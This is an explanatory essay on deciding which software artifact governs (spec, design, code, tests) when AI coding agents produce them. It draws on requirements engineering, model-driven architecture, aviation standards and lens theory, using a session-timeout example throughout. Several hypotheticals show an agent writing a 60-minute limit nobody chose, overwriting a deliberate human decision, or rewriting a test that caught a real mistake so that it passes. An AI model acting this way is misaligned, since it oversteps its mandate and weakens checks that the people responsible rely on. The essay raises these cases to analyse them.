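# Which artifact counts as ground truth when AI agents write the specification, design, code and tests

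## What does it mean for one artifact to be the ground truth?

Along with code, a software project usually produces statements of what the program is for, descriptions of how it should behave, plans for building it and tests of the result. Engineers call any recorded representation of a system, including the code, an artifact. When the artifacts of one system disagree, as they often do, somebody has to decide which to trust and which to repair. People commonly call the trusted one the ground truth. The phrase comes from remote sensing, where surveyors check an aerial image against measurements on the ground. The analogy is imperfect because the owner of a program often asks whether it should be different, while a surveyor doesn't ask that about the land.

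Until recently, different people tended to write the specification, design, code and tests, so when two of these disagreed there were usually two authors to ask. An AI coding agent, a language model with tools to read, edit and run a project's files, can now write all of them, and it often bases one on another.

### The artifacts

Intent underlies the artifacts. It is what the people responsible for a system want it to do, whether or not anyone has written it down. The table shows what each artifact for a savings management website might contain about how long a visitor stays logged in.

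| Artifact | What it records | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | What should be true in the world once the system is in use | Nobody who sits down at a computer can get into the previous user's account |
| Specification (spec) | How the system should behave at its boundary with the world, in prose or in a formal language | A session expires after 30 minutes without activity |
| Design | The parts of the system and how they work together | A session store keeps the time of each user's last request; the login service compares it with the clock |
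| Source code | The instructions that a computer carries out | A constant for the time limit and a function that refuses late requests |
| Test | An input to the program and the result to expect | Log in, move the clock forward 31 minutes, expect a refusal |
| Instruction file | Standing guidance that a coding agent reads when it starts work, in a file such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md | Ask before changing the login service |

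Engineers call the source of a test's expected result the test oracle. Here the oracle is the spec. The tester expects a refusal after 31 minutes because the spec sets the limit at 30. An agent that wrote the test by reading the code would have used the code as its oracle and expected whatever limit it found there.

In textbooks, work follows the order of the table, from requirement to code and test. Agents can follow that order too. Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced*, describe how Kiro, Amazon's tool for spec-driven development (in which a spec comes first and agents implement from it), produces separate files for requirements, design and tasks. But an agent can also read a source file and write the spec that the file seems to implement, write code to fit a set of tests, or revise the instruction file after the code changes.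 Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, surveys systems in which language models generate tests, runtime assertions, formal contracts and whole specifications, and argues that progress at one level helps the others. For instance, tests can validate an assertion, and assertions can guide the search for properties that hold across a module. Any artifact can therefore be a derived artifact, one that a person, a generator or an agent produced from another, and a reader can't tell from the name spec.md whether the file was written before the code or derived from it.

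### What happens and what should happen

The descriptive ground truth of a system is whatever settles what the system actually does, which is the running system itself. If a saver logs in, walks away for 45 minutes and comes back to an open account, then the session lasts longer than 30 minutes, no matter what anyone wrote. The source code comes close to settling this, but it is still a text, and what happens when it runs also depends on the environment. Turner points out in *Computational Intention* (2020) that running a program also tests the compiler, the operating system and the hardware beneath it. A setting on the live server may also end sessions after 20 minutes when the source file has a different number.

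The normative ground truth is whatever settles what the system should do, and the running system cannot settle that alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science* explains that if a device's function were simply whatever it does, no device could ever malfunction. The entry draws on Saul Kripke's remark that slipping gears are a fault in one machine and might be the intended mechanism in another, depending on what the designer intended. So the standard of correctness has to come from outside the device. Code is still evidence of intent, because a person may have chosen a value in it with care and customers may have come to rely on that value. That evidence can be strong, but someone has to weigh it against other evidence, and watching the program run for longer will not add to it.

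A project can name one artifact as authoritative, meaning that its members agree to follow it when it conflicts with another. This is useful because it tells everyone which file to edit, but it does not make that file an accurate record of what people want. Lahiri holds that only the user can judge whether a spec is correct.

### How a correct program can fail

Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson, then both at AT&T, worked out the standard account of how requirements, specs and the world fit together in *Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering* (1997). Carl Gunter, Elsa Gunter, Jackson and Zave later condensed it, as Zave recounts, into *A Reference Model for Requirements and Specifications* (2000). Its core is one line:

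W, S ⊢ R

W is a set of facts about the world in which the system will operate, S is the spec, and R is the requirement. W, S ⊢ R means that one can prove R from W and S. The program, one level below the spec, must satisfy S. If it does, and W is true, then R will hold.

Jackson (1997) uses a lift as an example in *The meaning of requirements*. The customer requires the car to stop at the floor the passenger asked for. The software can only switch the motor and read a sensor at each floor, so the spec can mention nothing else. It requires the software to switch the motor off when the sensor at the right floor comes on. Meeting the spec satisfies the customer's requirement because of how the machinery behaves. The sensor comes on when a rising car is 8.25 inches below the floor, and the car rises another 8 inches after the motor stops. The car therefore halts a quarter of an inch below the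 floor, which is close enough.

Now suppose the brake has worn, and the car rises 12 inches instead of 8. It stops 3.75 inches above the floor and somebody trips. The program met the spec exactly, and the spec was right for a lift with a good brake. The accident happened because a statement in W, that the car would rise 8 inches, was false.

Jackson insists that R must follow from W and S with no further knowledge of the environment. Anything else that the argument relies on has to go into W, where people can examine it. Jureta (2015), in *Requirements Problem and Solution Concepts for Adaptive Systems Engineering*, quotes the five conditions under which Zave and Jackson consider the work of requirements complete:

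1. The customer accepts every requirement, and together the requirements express everything the customer wants from the project.
2. Someone has checked that the statements about the world are true.
3. The spec stays within what the machine can sense and control, and does not refer to the future.
4. There is a proof of R from W and S.
5. There is a proof that W and S are consistent. Without it the fourth condition would be worthless, because in classical logic a contradiction proves anything.

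A computer can check the proofs in the last two steps. Zave and Jackson ask only for an informal check of the first two, and a formal one is hardly possible because one side of each comparison is not a text. However good the tools for the lower steps become, somebody still has to ask the customer and look at the world.

A false assumption about people can make a system fail, just as worn brakes can. Easterbrook's *What are requirements?* (2004) describes a door that opens to a valid password and is meant to keep unauthorised people out. The system works in an office. In a care home where residents share their passwords because they cannot remember them, the same software meets the same spec, but the building is not secure. Zave and Jackson would treat the assumption that residents keep their passwords to themselves as a fact, while Axel van Lamsweerde, according to *Mitigating Risks in Software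 Development through Effective Requirements Engineering* (2023), generally treats this sort of assumption as a demand on a part of the environment. On van Lamsweerde's view, the residents are responsible for making the assumption true, so they probably need to be told about it.

The savings website has the same structure. A limit of 30 minutes protects the previous user only if 30 minutes usually pass before the next person sits down. At a public library the next person often sits down sooner, so even a program that follows the spec perfectly leaves accounts open to strangers. A program can also break its spec and still meet a requirement. Suppose the owners want nobody to lose a half-finished application form, the form takes 45 minutes to fill in, and the browser contacts the server only at the end. A program that follows the 30-minute spec discards the form, while one that waits 60 minutes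 violates the spec but meets this requirement. This is possible because W, S ⊢ R makes the spec sufficient for the requirement, given the facts, but not necessary.

### One text, two uses

The spec has so far served as a norm and the running program as a fact. Turner argues that this difference comes from how people use the text, not from the kind of artifact it is. For example, "the greatest common divisor of two numbers is the largest number that divides both" is a piece of mathematics, and on its own it specifies nothing. It becomes a specification when someone takes it to govern a program. If the program then returns 3 for 12 and 18, where the answer is 6, the programmer keeps the sentence and fixes the program.

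Turner next imagines someone who finds the program on a scrap of paper, runs it on a series of inputs and guesses that it computes the greatest common divisor. The sentence is now a theory of the program. If the program returns 3 for 12 and 18, the theory is wrong and the sentence has to change. The conditions for the text and the program to agree are the same in both cases, but the cases differ in which one people will revise when the two disagree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes an earlier remark of Turner's that a customer whose new computer falls short of its specification expects a computer that meets the specification and would not be satisfied with a revised document.

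Requirements engineers had encountered the same issue in practice. *Deriving Specifications from Requirements* (Jackson and Zave, 1995) describes the software for a turnstile at a zoo, with the requirement that entries never exceed payments. The same statement is a wish before the turnstile is installed and a fact once it works. Jackson and Zave therefore use a description's place in the documents, rather than its wording, to show whether it is a wish or a fact, so that nobody has to rewrite everything when "the wishes come true".

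A text can also begin as a theory and become a standard. An analyst who interviews clients starts with a theory of what they want and corrects it when they object. Once the parties agree on it, it becomes the standard for the program. Turner borrows Wittgenstein's phrase to describe this change, saying that the proposition has "hardened into a rule".

When people are involved, somebody usually notices when a description of the code becomes a requirement. With agents, this can happen by accident. Suppose a developer asks an agent to document an old login module. The agent reads the code, finds a limit of 60 minutes and writes "sessions expire after 60 minutes" in a file in the specs folder. The sentence accurately describes the code. A week later, another agent uses the same file to rebuild the module. The sentence now works as a requirement, although its wording hasn't changed and no person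 ever decided that sessions should last an hour.

### Thirty minutes or sixty

Agarwal and colleagues, who studied spec-driven development through interviews, forum posts and public repositories, give an example in which the spec has a session expire after 30 minutes but the code has it expire after 60.

One explanation is implementation drift, where the agent departed from the spec while implementing it. People wanted 30, the agent wrote 60, and the code should be corrected. The other is spec decay, where someone later changed the code to 60 on purpose and nobody updated the spec. In that case, an agent that "corrects" the code to match the spec will undo a decision. The practitioners in the study had automated checks, such as scheduled reviews by agents and end-to-end tests, which could show that spec and code disagreed "but not which is wrong".

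The history of official advice on this setting suggests that we can't tell decay from drift by judging which number is more reasonable. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes guidelines on logging in, which divide systems by the level of assurance they need. At the middle level, AAL2, an earlier revision required users to log in again after no more than 30 minutes of inactivity. OpenID Foundation Japan's *Authenticator Assurance Levels* preserves a copy of that revision. The new revision, whose draft is NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2024), became final in July 2025 and advises an inactivity limit of no more than one hour at the same level. A team that took its 30 minutes from the old text might well have moved to 60 after reading the new one, which would be decay. But an agent might also have picked up the newer figure from its training data or a web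 search and written it in unprompted, which would be drift. In both cases the two files would contain the same two numbers, and the 60 would have an equally respectable source.

All the files may also be wrong. In the library example, both limits leave the account open to the next visitor. And if the 30 in the spec came from an agent's summary of an older version of the code, it was the agent's interpretation of that code and never a record of what anyone wanted.

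The version history helps a little. If the code has had 60 since its first commit, drift is more likely. If it had 30 for a year and then changed, decay is more likely, although an agent working on something else may also have made that change without anyone wanting it. Settling the question requires provenance, the record of who or what produced each figure and from which sources, and in particular whether a person responsible for the system ever chose 60. Neither the spec nor the code contains that record.

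## How did model-based engineering decide which artifact governs?

Machines wrote source code from higher-level descriptions for decades before coding agents existed. In model-based engineering, people describe a system in a model, often a set of diagrams with precise meanings, and a code generator turns the model into code. To change the system, they edit the model and run the generator again, so the model is the authoritative artifact and the code is derived from it. If the savings website worked this way, a 30 in the model and a 60 in the code would mean that somebody had edited the code by hand or that the generator had a bug. Either way, the code would be the file to correct, though the team still wouldn't know whether people wanted 30.

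### Model-driven architecture

The best-known version of this idea came from the Object Management Group (OMG), a trade association that publishes software standards. One of them is UML, the Unified Modeling Language, a notation for diagrams of software. According to OMG's *MDA Specifications*, members voted in late 2001 to base the group's standards on model-driven architecture (MDA). They wanted a company's description of its business to outlast the technology that it ran on, so they separated the two. Miller and Mukerji (2003), in *MDA Guide Version 1.0.1*, define three models:

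| Model | What it describes | For the savings website |
|---|---|---|
| Computation-independent model (CIM) | The situation in which people will use the system, in their own vocabulary | A saver walks away from a shared computer and a stranger sits down |
| Platform-independent model (PIM) | What the system does, without the details of any technology | A session closes 30 minutes after the last activity |
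| Platform-specific model (PSM) | How the system does this on a chosen platform | A Java component with a timeout setting and a database table of login times |

The computation-independent model (CIM) covers roughly what Zave and Jackson call the requirement and the facts about the world, while the platform-independent model (PIM) covers the specification and some of the design.

To turn the PIM into the PSM, an architect picks a platform and a mapping, which is a set of rules for translating elements of one model into elements of the other. A rule might turn every entity that the PIM labels "sharable" into one kind of Java component and every other entity into an ordinary class. Platform-specific choices do not belong in the PIM, so the architect adds them as marks, which Miller and Mukerji compare to notes on a transparent sheet laid over the model. If a rule needs information that the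 model lacks, the tool prompts the user for it and stores the answer as another mark. The tool then produces the PSM and a record of transformation, which lists what each element of the PIM became and which part of the mapping was used.

A tool can also generate code directly from the PIM, but only after a lot of preparation. The PIM must describe the system's complete behaviour in an action language, which is in effect a programming language for models. Someone must already have settled the architecture and written a mapping for each platform. Miller and Mukerji expect these conditions in organisations that build many similar systems and can reuse the work.

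MDA therefore asked people who maintained models to be about as exact as programmers. OMG's *Model Driven Architecture* (2001), the draft that set out the approach, defines a model as a formal specification written in a language that gives every construct a definite meaning. Source code counts as a model under this definition, but boxes and arrows without such meanings are only an informal diagram. In the draft's example of a transfer from a checking account to a savings account, the modeller has to state that the checking balance covers the amount, that both accounts belong to the same customer, and what each balance will be afterwards.

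The drafting team thought full automation feasible only in constrained settings, such as those with no older system to accommodate, and expected that people would have to improve the generated results for the foreseeable future. That is a problem if the model is supposed to govern, because the next run of the generator may erase improvements made by hand unless somebody carries them back into the model, as round-trip engineering tools try to do.

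### Where the model became the source, and where it did not

The model did govern in GeneXus, a tool for building business systems. *The Obsolescence of High-Level Code* (Di Santi, 2026) recounts that GeneXus users maintained a knowledge base of data definitions, business rules, transactions and reports. The generator turned this into COBOL, RPG, Java or C#, which the developers did not read. When the knowledge base changed, it also generated the database changes. Business applications have much in common, so a fixed set of concepts could cover most of what customers asked for.

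Embedded control, the software inside cars, aircraft and medical devices, is another. Engineers there use tools such as Simulink and SCADE to draw a controller as a diagram of connected blocks, run the diagram as a simulation and generate code from it. *Model-Based Engineering for Embedded Systems in Practice* (Marko, Liebel and colleagues, 2014) surveyed 112 people, mostly at large companies, and found that Simulink and its sister products were the most common modelling tools. Over 70 respondents used models for simulation and code generation. This is good evidence that models serve as source in this field, but the survey can't reliably show how often, because it went mainly to partners in European research projects and to the researchers' contacts, and 86 respondents called themselves promoters of the approach while none called themselves opponents.

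The model had much less authority among developers in general. Gorschek, Tempero and Angelis (2014), in *On the use of software design models in software development practice*, asked 3,785 developers how often design models guided their coding. Of these, 48.6% answered never or less than 10% of the time, and about 11% said more than 75% of the time. These figures are on the high side, since the survey counted a whiteboard sketch as a model. Developers seldom updated a model after drawing it, and the more experienced ones used models less. Forward and Lethbridge (2008) had similarly found that 113 practitioners used modelling tools mainly for documentation and early design and generated little code with them. Most of these people used models to agree on a plan as a group, and then worked from the code.

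Other surveys give higher figures. Marko and colleagues cite one in which 68% of 155 Italian professionals used models always or sometimes, though Gorschek and colleagues suspect that people who don't use models were less inclined to answer it. Using a model sometimes also doesn't mean treating it as correct when it conflicts with the code.

*The State of Practice in Model-Driven Engineering* (Whittle, Hutchinson and Rouncefield, 2014) surveyed 450 people who had already adopted the approach and interviewed 22 more. Reported productivity changes ranged from a 27% loss to an 800% gain, with most companies gaining 20 to 30%. The costs of training and reorganisation could easily cancel a gain of that size. Adopters rarely generated whole systems, and only two interviewees said they used MDA. The successful companies mostly wrote small languages for narrow domains, sometimes in as little as two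 weeks, and generated the parts of the system that suited them.

Two of their cases show how code regained its authority. In one company, management imposed a commercial tool that did not fit how the developers worked, so they "hacked it, messed with the generated code, and circumvented it when they had to". After that, the model no longer described the whole system. In the other case, a team generated code for government information systems, and certification costs rose eightfold because the code was inefficient and hard to read. The certifiers still had to examine the code, even if the developers were content to work from the model.

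### The rule in aviation software

Aviation has the most explicit rule about which artifact governs a model. Aviation authorities accept the DO-178C standard as a way to show that airborne software is fit to fly. Engineers who follow it refine the system's requirements into high-level requirements, which cover what the software does, and then into low-level requirements, which are detailed enough to write code from. They trace each requirement to its parent at the level above. If a requirement has no parent, they must label it, confusingly, a "derived requirement" and pass it to the people who assess the safety of the whole system. If an agent wrote a 60-minute limit into a design unprompted, that limit would be a derived requirement.

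DO-331 is the supplement to DO-178C for teams that use models. It distinguishes a specification model, which expresses high-level requirements, from a design model, which contains low-level requirements and architecture. LDRA, which makes testing tools, says the two models replace textual high-level and low-level requirements. A consultancy's guide to the supplement, *Model-Based Development and Verification Supplement to DO-178C and DO-278A*, explains that if engineers can write code from a model, it is a design model and must have parent requirements. *Qualified Model Verification*, by Simulink's maker MathWorks, adds that engineers must trace a Simulink design to the high-level requirements.

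DO-331 does not allow a single model to serve as both high-level and low-level requirements. Practice was looser under the previous standard, DO-178B, which dates from 1992 and did not cover modelling. Potter, of MathWorks, compared several ways to satisfy DO-178B, one of which used a single Simulink model for both levels. DO-331 also requires the requirements behind a model to be kept outside that model. TASKING's *DO-331/ED-216 Model-Based Development and Verification Supplement* includes a table from DO-331 showing five permitted arrangements of requirements, models and code. All five list "requirements from which the Model is developed" above the first model.

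The lift from Jackson's example shows why this is useful. Suppose an engineer draws a design model in which the motor switches off at the sensor for the wrong floor. The generated code and the simulation will both stop the car at the wrong floor, and any tests generated from the model will pass. (Over 40 respondents in the survey by Marko and colleagues generated test cases from models.) The mistake becomes visible only when somebody compares the model with a separate statement that the car should stop where the passenger asked, because the wrong floor is correct according to the model.

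Engineers normally review source code against the low-level requirements. They can skip that review if the code generator is qualified, meaning that its makers have shown the authorities, with evidence about as rigorous as for the airborne software itself, that the code it produces matches the model. If the authority agrees, they can also skip some of the low-level testing. SCADE's generator is qualified. For Simulink, MathWorks instead sells an inspection tool that compares each piece of generated code with the model it came from. Either way, the team must still review the model against its parent requirements and test the finished program on the hardware.

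### The Defense Department's source of truth

The US Department of Defense (DoD) uses language that seems to go further. The second of the five goals in its 2018 digital engineering strategy is to provide an "authoritative source of truth" (Nartatez and Henry, *Assessing the Impact on the Department's M&S Enterprise*). In December 2023, the DoD made this approach policy in Instruction 5000.97, *Digital Engineering* (DoD, 2023), which says that digital models and their underlying data provide the source of truth. The Office of Systems Engineering & Architecture's *Engineering of Defense Systems* (2026) still has nearly the same wording.

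Model-based engineering gives authority to a maintained collection of models and data, mainly so that people know where to look. If two contractors have different figures for the weight of a wing, they both use the one in the designated model so that their parts will fit the same aircraft. Once someone has built the wing, weighing it determines the correct figure. A summary of the DoD (2024) instruction also advises programs to make the models contract deliverables and to secure the intellectual property rights, so part of the purpose is to prevent a supplier from holding the only good copy.

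Officials expect engineers to verify, validate and accredit a model for its intended use, and do not treat the collection as correct by definition. Laskey, Farinacci and Diaz (2021), of the research organisation MITRE, write that the governance process should ensure the "consistency and accuracy" of the authoritative source, which implies that the source can be wrong.

### From generators to agents

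A coding agent working from an English spec is only partly like a generator working from a model. People could stop reading generated code because the generators had particular properties, which a language model has only in part. OMG's members made a similar comparison between generators and compilers. Miller and Mukerji call generation from models another level of compilation, and recall that programmers at first doubted that the compiler for FORTRAN, an early programming language, could match code written by hand. Those doubts proved wrong, and programmers today rarely read what a compiler produces.

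One is fixed meaning. Di Santi attributes the reliability of GeneXus to its metamodel, the fixed set of things that a model can contain. Each construct has one translation, so a person who understands the model knows what the code will do. English is less precise. For example, "A session expires after 30 minutes without activity" does not specify whether a page that refreshes itself counts as activity. In a formal modelling language, the modeller has to connect the timer to a particular event, and a tool can reject a model that omits this connection. An agent can ask about the refresh, as an MDA tool prompts for a missing mark, but it can also choose a plausible behaviour without asking, and the decision is then recorded only in the code. A formal spec removes much of this ambiguity, although the agent can still misapply the spec.

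Repeatable output also helps, mainly because evidence about one run then applies to the next. A deterministic generator gives the same code for the same model, so a team that changes a value in the model from 30 to 20 can compare the old and new code and expect to see one changed number. The team can also fix a bug in the generator once, for every later run. A language model usually writes different code each time, and changing one line of the spec may also change how the new program handles errors. Vendors can reduce this variation by fixing the language model's random choices, but it may still misread a sentence the same way every time.

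Di Santi wants people to maintain the spec and let agents regenerate the program. Di Santi accepts that successive versions may share no structure, and tests whether they behave alike. The experiment used a small program that decides whether a user may perform an action. Its frozen spec had a fixed table of policies, a strict input format and a rule that a denial overrides a permission. An agent wrote ten versions in LLVM's low-level language, which compilers use as an intermediate step, without seeing earlier versions. All ten passed a comparison with an independently written reference program on boundary cases, malformed requests and 1,000 random requests.

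This result is encouraging for people who care more about behaviour than text. However, the spec was about as exact as a formal model and left the agent little to interpret. Di Santi presents the result as evidence of coherence on the cases tested rather than as proof of correctness. Confidence in the result also came from the reference program, which somebody had to write separately. Large applications with specs in ordinary prose rarely have such a program.

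Qualification is the hardest property to transfer to language models. To qualify a generator, its makers state what it must produce for every construct in its input language and show that it does. It is hard to see how anyone could write that statement for a language model that accepts any English text. Each new version of the model would also need fresh evidence. A good record on past projects supports some trust, but unlike qualification, it doesn't cover every permitted input.

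Teams can still borrow from aviation without qualifying the agent. They can check each piece of code the agent writes against the spec, as MathWorks' inspection tool does for Simulink, instead of relying on the agent. Or they can have the agent draw the design model and let a qualified generator produce the code. People could then skip the code review for the same reasons as before, but somebody would have to review the model against requirements that the agent had not derived from it.

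## What can rules for synchronising artifacts decide, and what can they not?

Round-trip engineering tools let people edit either the model or the code, and apply each change to the other. If a developer adds a field to a class in the code, the tool adds it to the class diagram. If an architect renames the class in the diagram, the tool renames it in the code. This works tolerably for class diagrams, because object-oriented languages have classes too. It works less well for state diagrams, because a tool may turn the states and transitions into ordinary if-statements and then fail to recognise them when it reads the code back.

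Researchers call any automated way of checking and restoring consistency between artifacts a bidirectional transformation. In *Theory and Practice of Networks of Models*, Perdita Stevens (2021) says people need one when information sits in separate parts, people will keep recording decisions in more than one of those parts, and a change in one may require a change in another. If people edit only the spec, an agent can regenerate the code from it. Once somebody also fixes a bug directly in the code, regenerating it may erase a decision recorded there.

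### Two laws and a spec

The simplest bidirectional transformation is a lens. The idea has its roots in databases, where, as *Coequalisers under the Lens* (2022) recounts, Bancilhon and Spyratos worked in 1981 on what should happen to the stored data when someone edits a view computed from it. A lens has a source s, a view v and two functions. The function get computes the view from the source. The function put takes a changed view and the old source, and returns a new source. It needs the old source because the view leaves things out. A lens should obey two laws, here in the argument order of *Bidirectionalization For The Common People* (2025):

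get(put(v, s)) = v  (PutGet)

put(get(s), s) = s  (GetPut)

PutGet means that an edit to the view is still there after the tool writes it into the source and recomputes the view. GetPut means that writing back an unchanged view leaves the source unchanged. Stevens calls a transformation "hippocratic" if it leaves consistent artifacts alone, after the doctor's rule of doing no harm.

Suppose the login module of the savings website contains two numbers. Sessions end after 60 minutes without activity, and after 55 minutes the site warns the saver. The spec mentions only the limit, so the spec is a view of the code:

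get(60, 55) = 60

Now somebody changes the spec to 30. By PutGet, the limit in the code must become 30. Neither law settles what happens to the warning, and put could follow any of these rules:

| Rule for put | New code | What an idle saver sees |
|---|---|---|
| Change only the limit | (30, 55) | No warning, because the session ends 25 minutes before the warning is due |
| Move the warning by the same amount as the limit | (30, 25) | A warning five minutes before the session ends |
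| Delete the warning whenever the limit changes | (30, none) | No warning |

All three rules obey both laws. Each puts a limit of 30 in the code, which satisfies PutGet. If the spec still has 60, the first rule writes 60 over 60, the second moves the warning by zero minutes and the third does nothing, which satisfies GetPut. *Retentive Lenses* (2020) gives another example, in which the source is a number and a piece of text, and the view shows only the number. One lawful put replaces the number and keeps the text, while another also empties the text whenever the number has changed. A database tool can therefore obey both laws and still erase important data that the view doesn't show.

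A stricter law narrows the choice. *Towards a Complete Picture of Lens Laws* (2019) lists it with the others:

put(v′, put(v, s)) = put(v′, s)  (PutPut)

Under PutPut, a later edit completely overwrites the effect of an earlier one. If somebody changes the spec from 60 to 30 and then back to 60, the code must return to (60, 55). The rule that deletes the warning violates PutPut, because the warning doesn't come back. The other two rules satisfy it, so a tool may satisfy all the laws, including PutPut, and still leave savers with a warning that never appears.

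Choosing between those two requires a policy that the laws don't supply. One possible policy is to disturb people's work as little as possible. In *Towards a Principle of Least Surprise for bidirectional transformations*, Cheney, Gibbons and colleagues begin by observing that people don't want an automatic repair to disrupt their deliberate decisions. But it is not obvious what counts as a small disturbance. Changing only the limit alters one number instead of two, but it defeats somebody's decision to warn savers before logging them out.

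Another option is to give the tool more information about the edit. *Coequalisers under the Lens* gives examples where a tool could make a better repair if it had a record of what changed in the view as well as what the view now contains. If the editor had chosen a command such as "bring the whole logout sequence forward by 30 minutes", the right place for the warning would be clear. Stevens agrees that such records can be very helpful, but works only with the artifacts themselves so that people can edit them with any tool. A coding agent has an advantage here because it can read the message attached to a change or ask whoever made it.

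These policies choose between ways of carrying out an edit to the spec. They don't help a team that finds 30 in the spec and 60 in the code and doesn't know which one somebody edited. Running put would leave 30 in both files, and running get would leave 60. Put is the right repair for implementation drift and get is right for spec decay, but both results are consistent, and the laws give no reason to prefer either.

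The example also simplified the spec by assuming that a tool could compute all of it from the code. A real spec may explain that the limit is short because savers use library computers, and no function can recover that reason from a constant in a source file. Symmetric lenses deal with this case. *KBX* (2024), which uses them to synchronise system designs, explains that such a lens keeps a complement, an extra store for information that one side or the other lacks. Such a tool can copy a new limit into the spec without losing the explanation. It may then produce "60 minutes, because savers use library computers", which gives the reason for the old limit as the reason for the new one.

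### More than two artifacts

Adding a third artifact can make even PutGet too strict. *Lenses for Partially-Specified States (Extended Version)* (2026) considers several views that share one source, such as a spec and a help page that both take the time limit from the code. If someone changes the limit in the spec and submits both views together, the change passes through the code to the help page. The help page they get back then differs from the one they submitted, although the tool preserved their edit. The paper therefore requires only that the tool preserve the edits, not that it return both views unchanged. If one person sets the limit to 30 in the spec and another sets it to 45 on the help page, no put can preserve both edits.

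Software projects rarely have a single source from which everything else can be derived. *Connecting software build with maintaining consistency between models* (Stevens, 2020) describes a network in which different teams maintain a design model, the code, the tests and a safety model. The design model must conform to the metamodel of its modelling language. The code must contain the classes in the design and pass the tests. If the safety model classifies the system as safety-critical, the tests must exercise enough of the code.

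Suppose one team changes the design while another changes the tests, and the code now disagrees with both. A tool could repair the code first to match the design and then to pass the tests, or in the opposite order. The two orders will generally produce different code, and Stevens thinks it quite likely that nobody will want either result.

Stevens's remedy is an orientation model that records which artifacts the tool may change and in which direction it should apply each repair. Artifacts that the tool must not change are "authoritative", either for one run or always. For instance, nobody should change the UML standard because one team's diagram breaks its rules, but a team still developing its own small modelling language might well change the language. Each artifact that the tool may change has a builder, a program that tries to make the artifact consistent with all its neighbours at once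 and can ask a person for help.

The same network gives very different results under different orientations. If the design and tests are authoritative, the tool has to change the code until it passes the tests. If only the design and the safety model are authoritative, the tool first updates the code from the design and then updates the tests to fit the code. It could then change a test that had caught a real mistake so that the test passes. Stevens regards choosing the orientation as part of managing the project, and the tool only applies that choice.

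Protecting more artifacts doesn't always help. If the spec limits sessions to 30 minutes, a test requires one to last 45, and both are authoritative, then no code can satisfy both. The builder can only fail and report the conflict, which is probably the most useful thing it could do. Stevens also points out that in a network of pairwise repairs, the available repairs may be unable to reach a consistent state even when one exists, or there may be several consistent states, so that the outcome depends on the order of repairs.

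Checking the artifacts two at a time can also miss a conflict altogether, as Nuseibeh, Easterbrook and Russo show in *Making Inconsistency Respectable in Software Development* with a small logical example. The savings website could have the same problem:

- The spec ends a session after 30 minutes without contact from the browser.
- The design has the browser contact the server only when the saver submits a form.
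- The requirement is that a saver can spend 45 minutes on a form without losing it.

Any two of these can hold together, but not all three. A 30-minute limit is compatible with a 45-minute form if the browser contacts the server while the user fills it in. If the browser doesn't contact the server, the form still works as long as the limit is longer than 45 minutes. A tool that compares only pairs would therefore miss the conflict.

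### Repairs that never settle

*Termination and Expressiveness of Execution Strategies for Networks of Bidirectional Model Transformations* (Klare and Gleitze, 2023) studies when a tool can synchronise artifacts by repairing pairs of them until nothing changes. Its practical example has a UML diagram, Java code and a description of the system's web interface. An architect adds an interface to the diagram, and one repair adds it to the Java code. A second repair adds a matching address to the web description, but also adds a Java class to handle the requests. The diagram lacks this class, so the first repair has to run again. An earlier version of the work, *Finding a Universal Execution Strategy for Model Transformation Networks* (Gleitze, Klare and Burger, 2021), notes that running each repair once is correct only if the network has no loops or the repairs don't interfere.

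Allowing each repair two or ten runs doesn't solve the problem in general, because for any fixed limit, some network needs more. Klare and Gleitze construct a row of artifacts that each contain a number. Each repair copies the larger of two neighbouring numbers into both artifacts, but repair number j adds one first if the larger number is j. The odd-numbered repairs are at one end of the row and the even-numbered ones at the other, so the growing number has to be copied back and forth. With n repairs in the row, one of them must run at least n times before all the artifacts agree.

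Without a limit, the repairs may run forever. Klare and Gleitze prove this by building networks that simulate Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer. No procedure can decide for every Turing machine whether it will stop, so none can decide for every network whether its repairs will end. A strategy that always stops must therefore fail on some networks that it could have made consistent. Klare and Gleitze assume that all the repairs follow one coherent notion of consistency, so the proof doesn't depend on contradictory demands. They recommend a strategy that sometimes fails but makes it easier to find out why.

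The result concerns arbitrary networks, and many real ones are simple enough to settle quickly. It is still a warning for teams that have one agent update the spec to match the code, another change the code to fit the tests, and a third revise the tests from the spec. These updates form a loop, and each agent may also add material, like the Java class in the example. Even if the loop settles, the final version may depend more on which agent ran last than on anything a person decided.

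### One store with many views

Colin Atkinson and colleagues proposed avoiding synchronisation between artifacts by keeping all the information in one place. Their approach, orthographic software modelling, uses a single underlying model from which tools generate the views people need, much as an engineer can draw the same machine part from the front or the side. Klare, Kramer and colleagues (2021), in *Enabling consistency in view-based system development*, define the single underlying model as a complete description of everything known about the system, with no redundant or implicitly dependent information, so by definition it can't contradict itself.

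A developer makes a change by editing a view, which may be temporarily inconsistent, as Java code usually is when someone is halfway through a line. To share the work, the developer sends the changes back to the central model through a transformation that must leave the model consistent. This is a lens again, with the central model as the source, so somebody still has to choose how the put function handles whatever the view doesn't show.

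The harder practical problem is defining a language for the central model. It would have to express every concept any participant needs, and Klare and colleagues consider such a language too complex to define, use and keep up to date. The makers of a car's control units, for example, may use one language for the software's architecture, another for the behaviour of its components and a third for how the software runs on the processor's cores. In the Vitruvius project, Klare and colleagues therefore build a virtual single underlying model. The existing models stay in their own languages, explicit rules keep them consistent, and developers work through views as if there were one store. One rule turns a component named WebGUI in the architecture into a Java package and a class named WebGUIImpl. This makes a single underlying model more usable, but the views still depend on a network of models,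 with the problems of order and termination that Klare and Gleitze describe.

A single store holds the limit in one place, so the spec, the code and the help page cannot show different values. But if an agent writes 60 into the store when people wanted 30, every view will show 60, and there will be no mismatch to alert anyone. Aviation engineers working under DO-331 would still have separate requirements to check the number against, but under a strict single underlying model those requirements would count as redundant.

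### Leaving the disagreement in place

Researchers in another software engineering tradition start from the people whose views differ. They let each participant keep a separate partial description, called a viewpoint, and record the relationships that should hold between viewpoints. In *Inconsistency Handling in Multi-perspective Specifications*, Finkelstein, Gabbay and colleagues (1994) proposed treating an inconsistency between viewpoints as a trigger for further work, though not necessarily for removing it at once.

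Nuseibeh and colleagues argue that trying to maintain consistency at all times is counterproductive because it forces teams to commit to a design too early and can drop somebody's point of view. For example, the bank's fraud team might want sessions to end after 30 minutes, while the team that supports disabled customers wants 60 because some savers need longer to read a page. If one team edits the spec and the other gets the code changed, a synchronising tool would copy one number over the other within seconds. That would erase the best evidence that the teams disagree and still need to make a decision.

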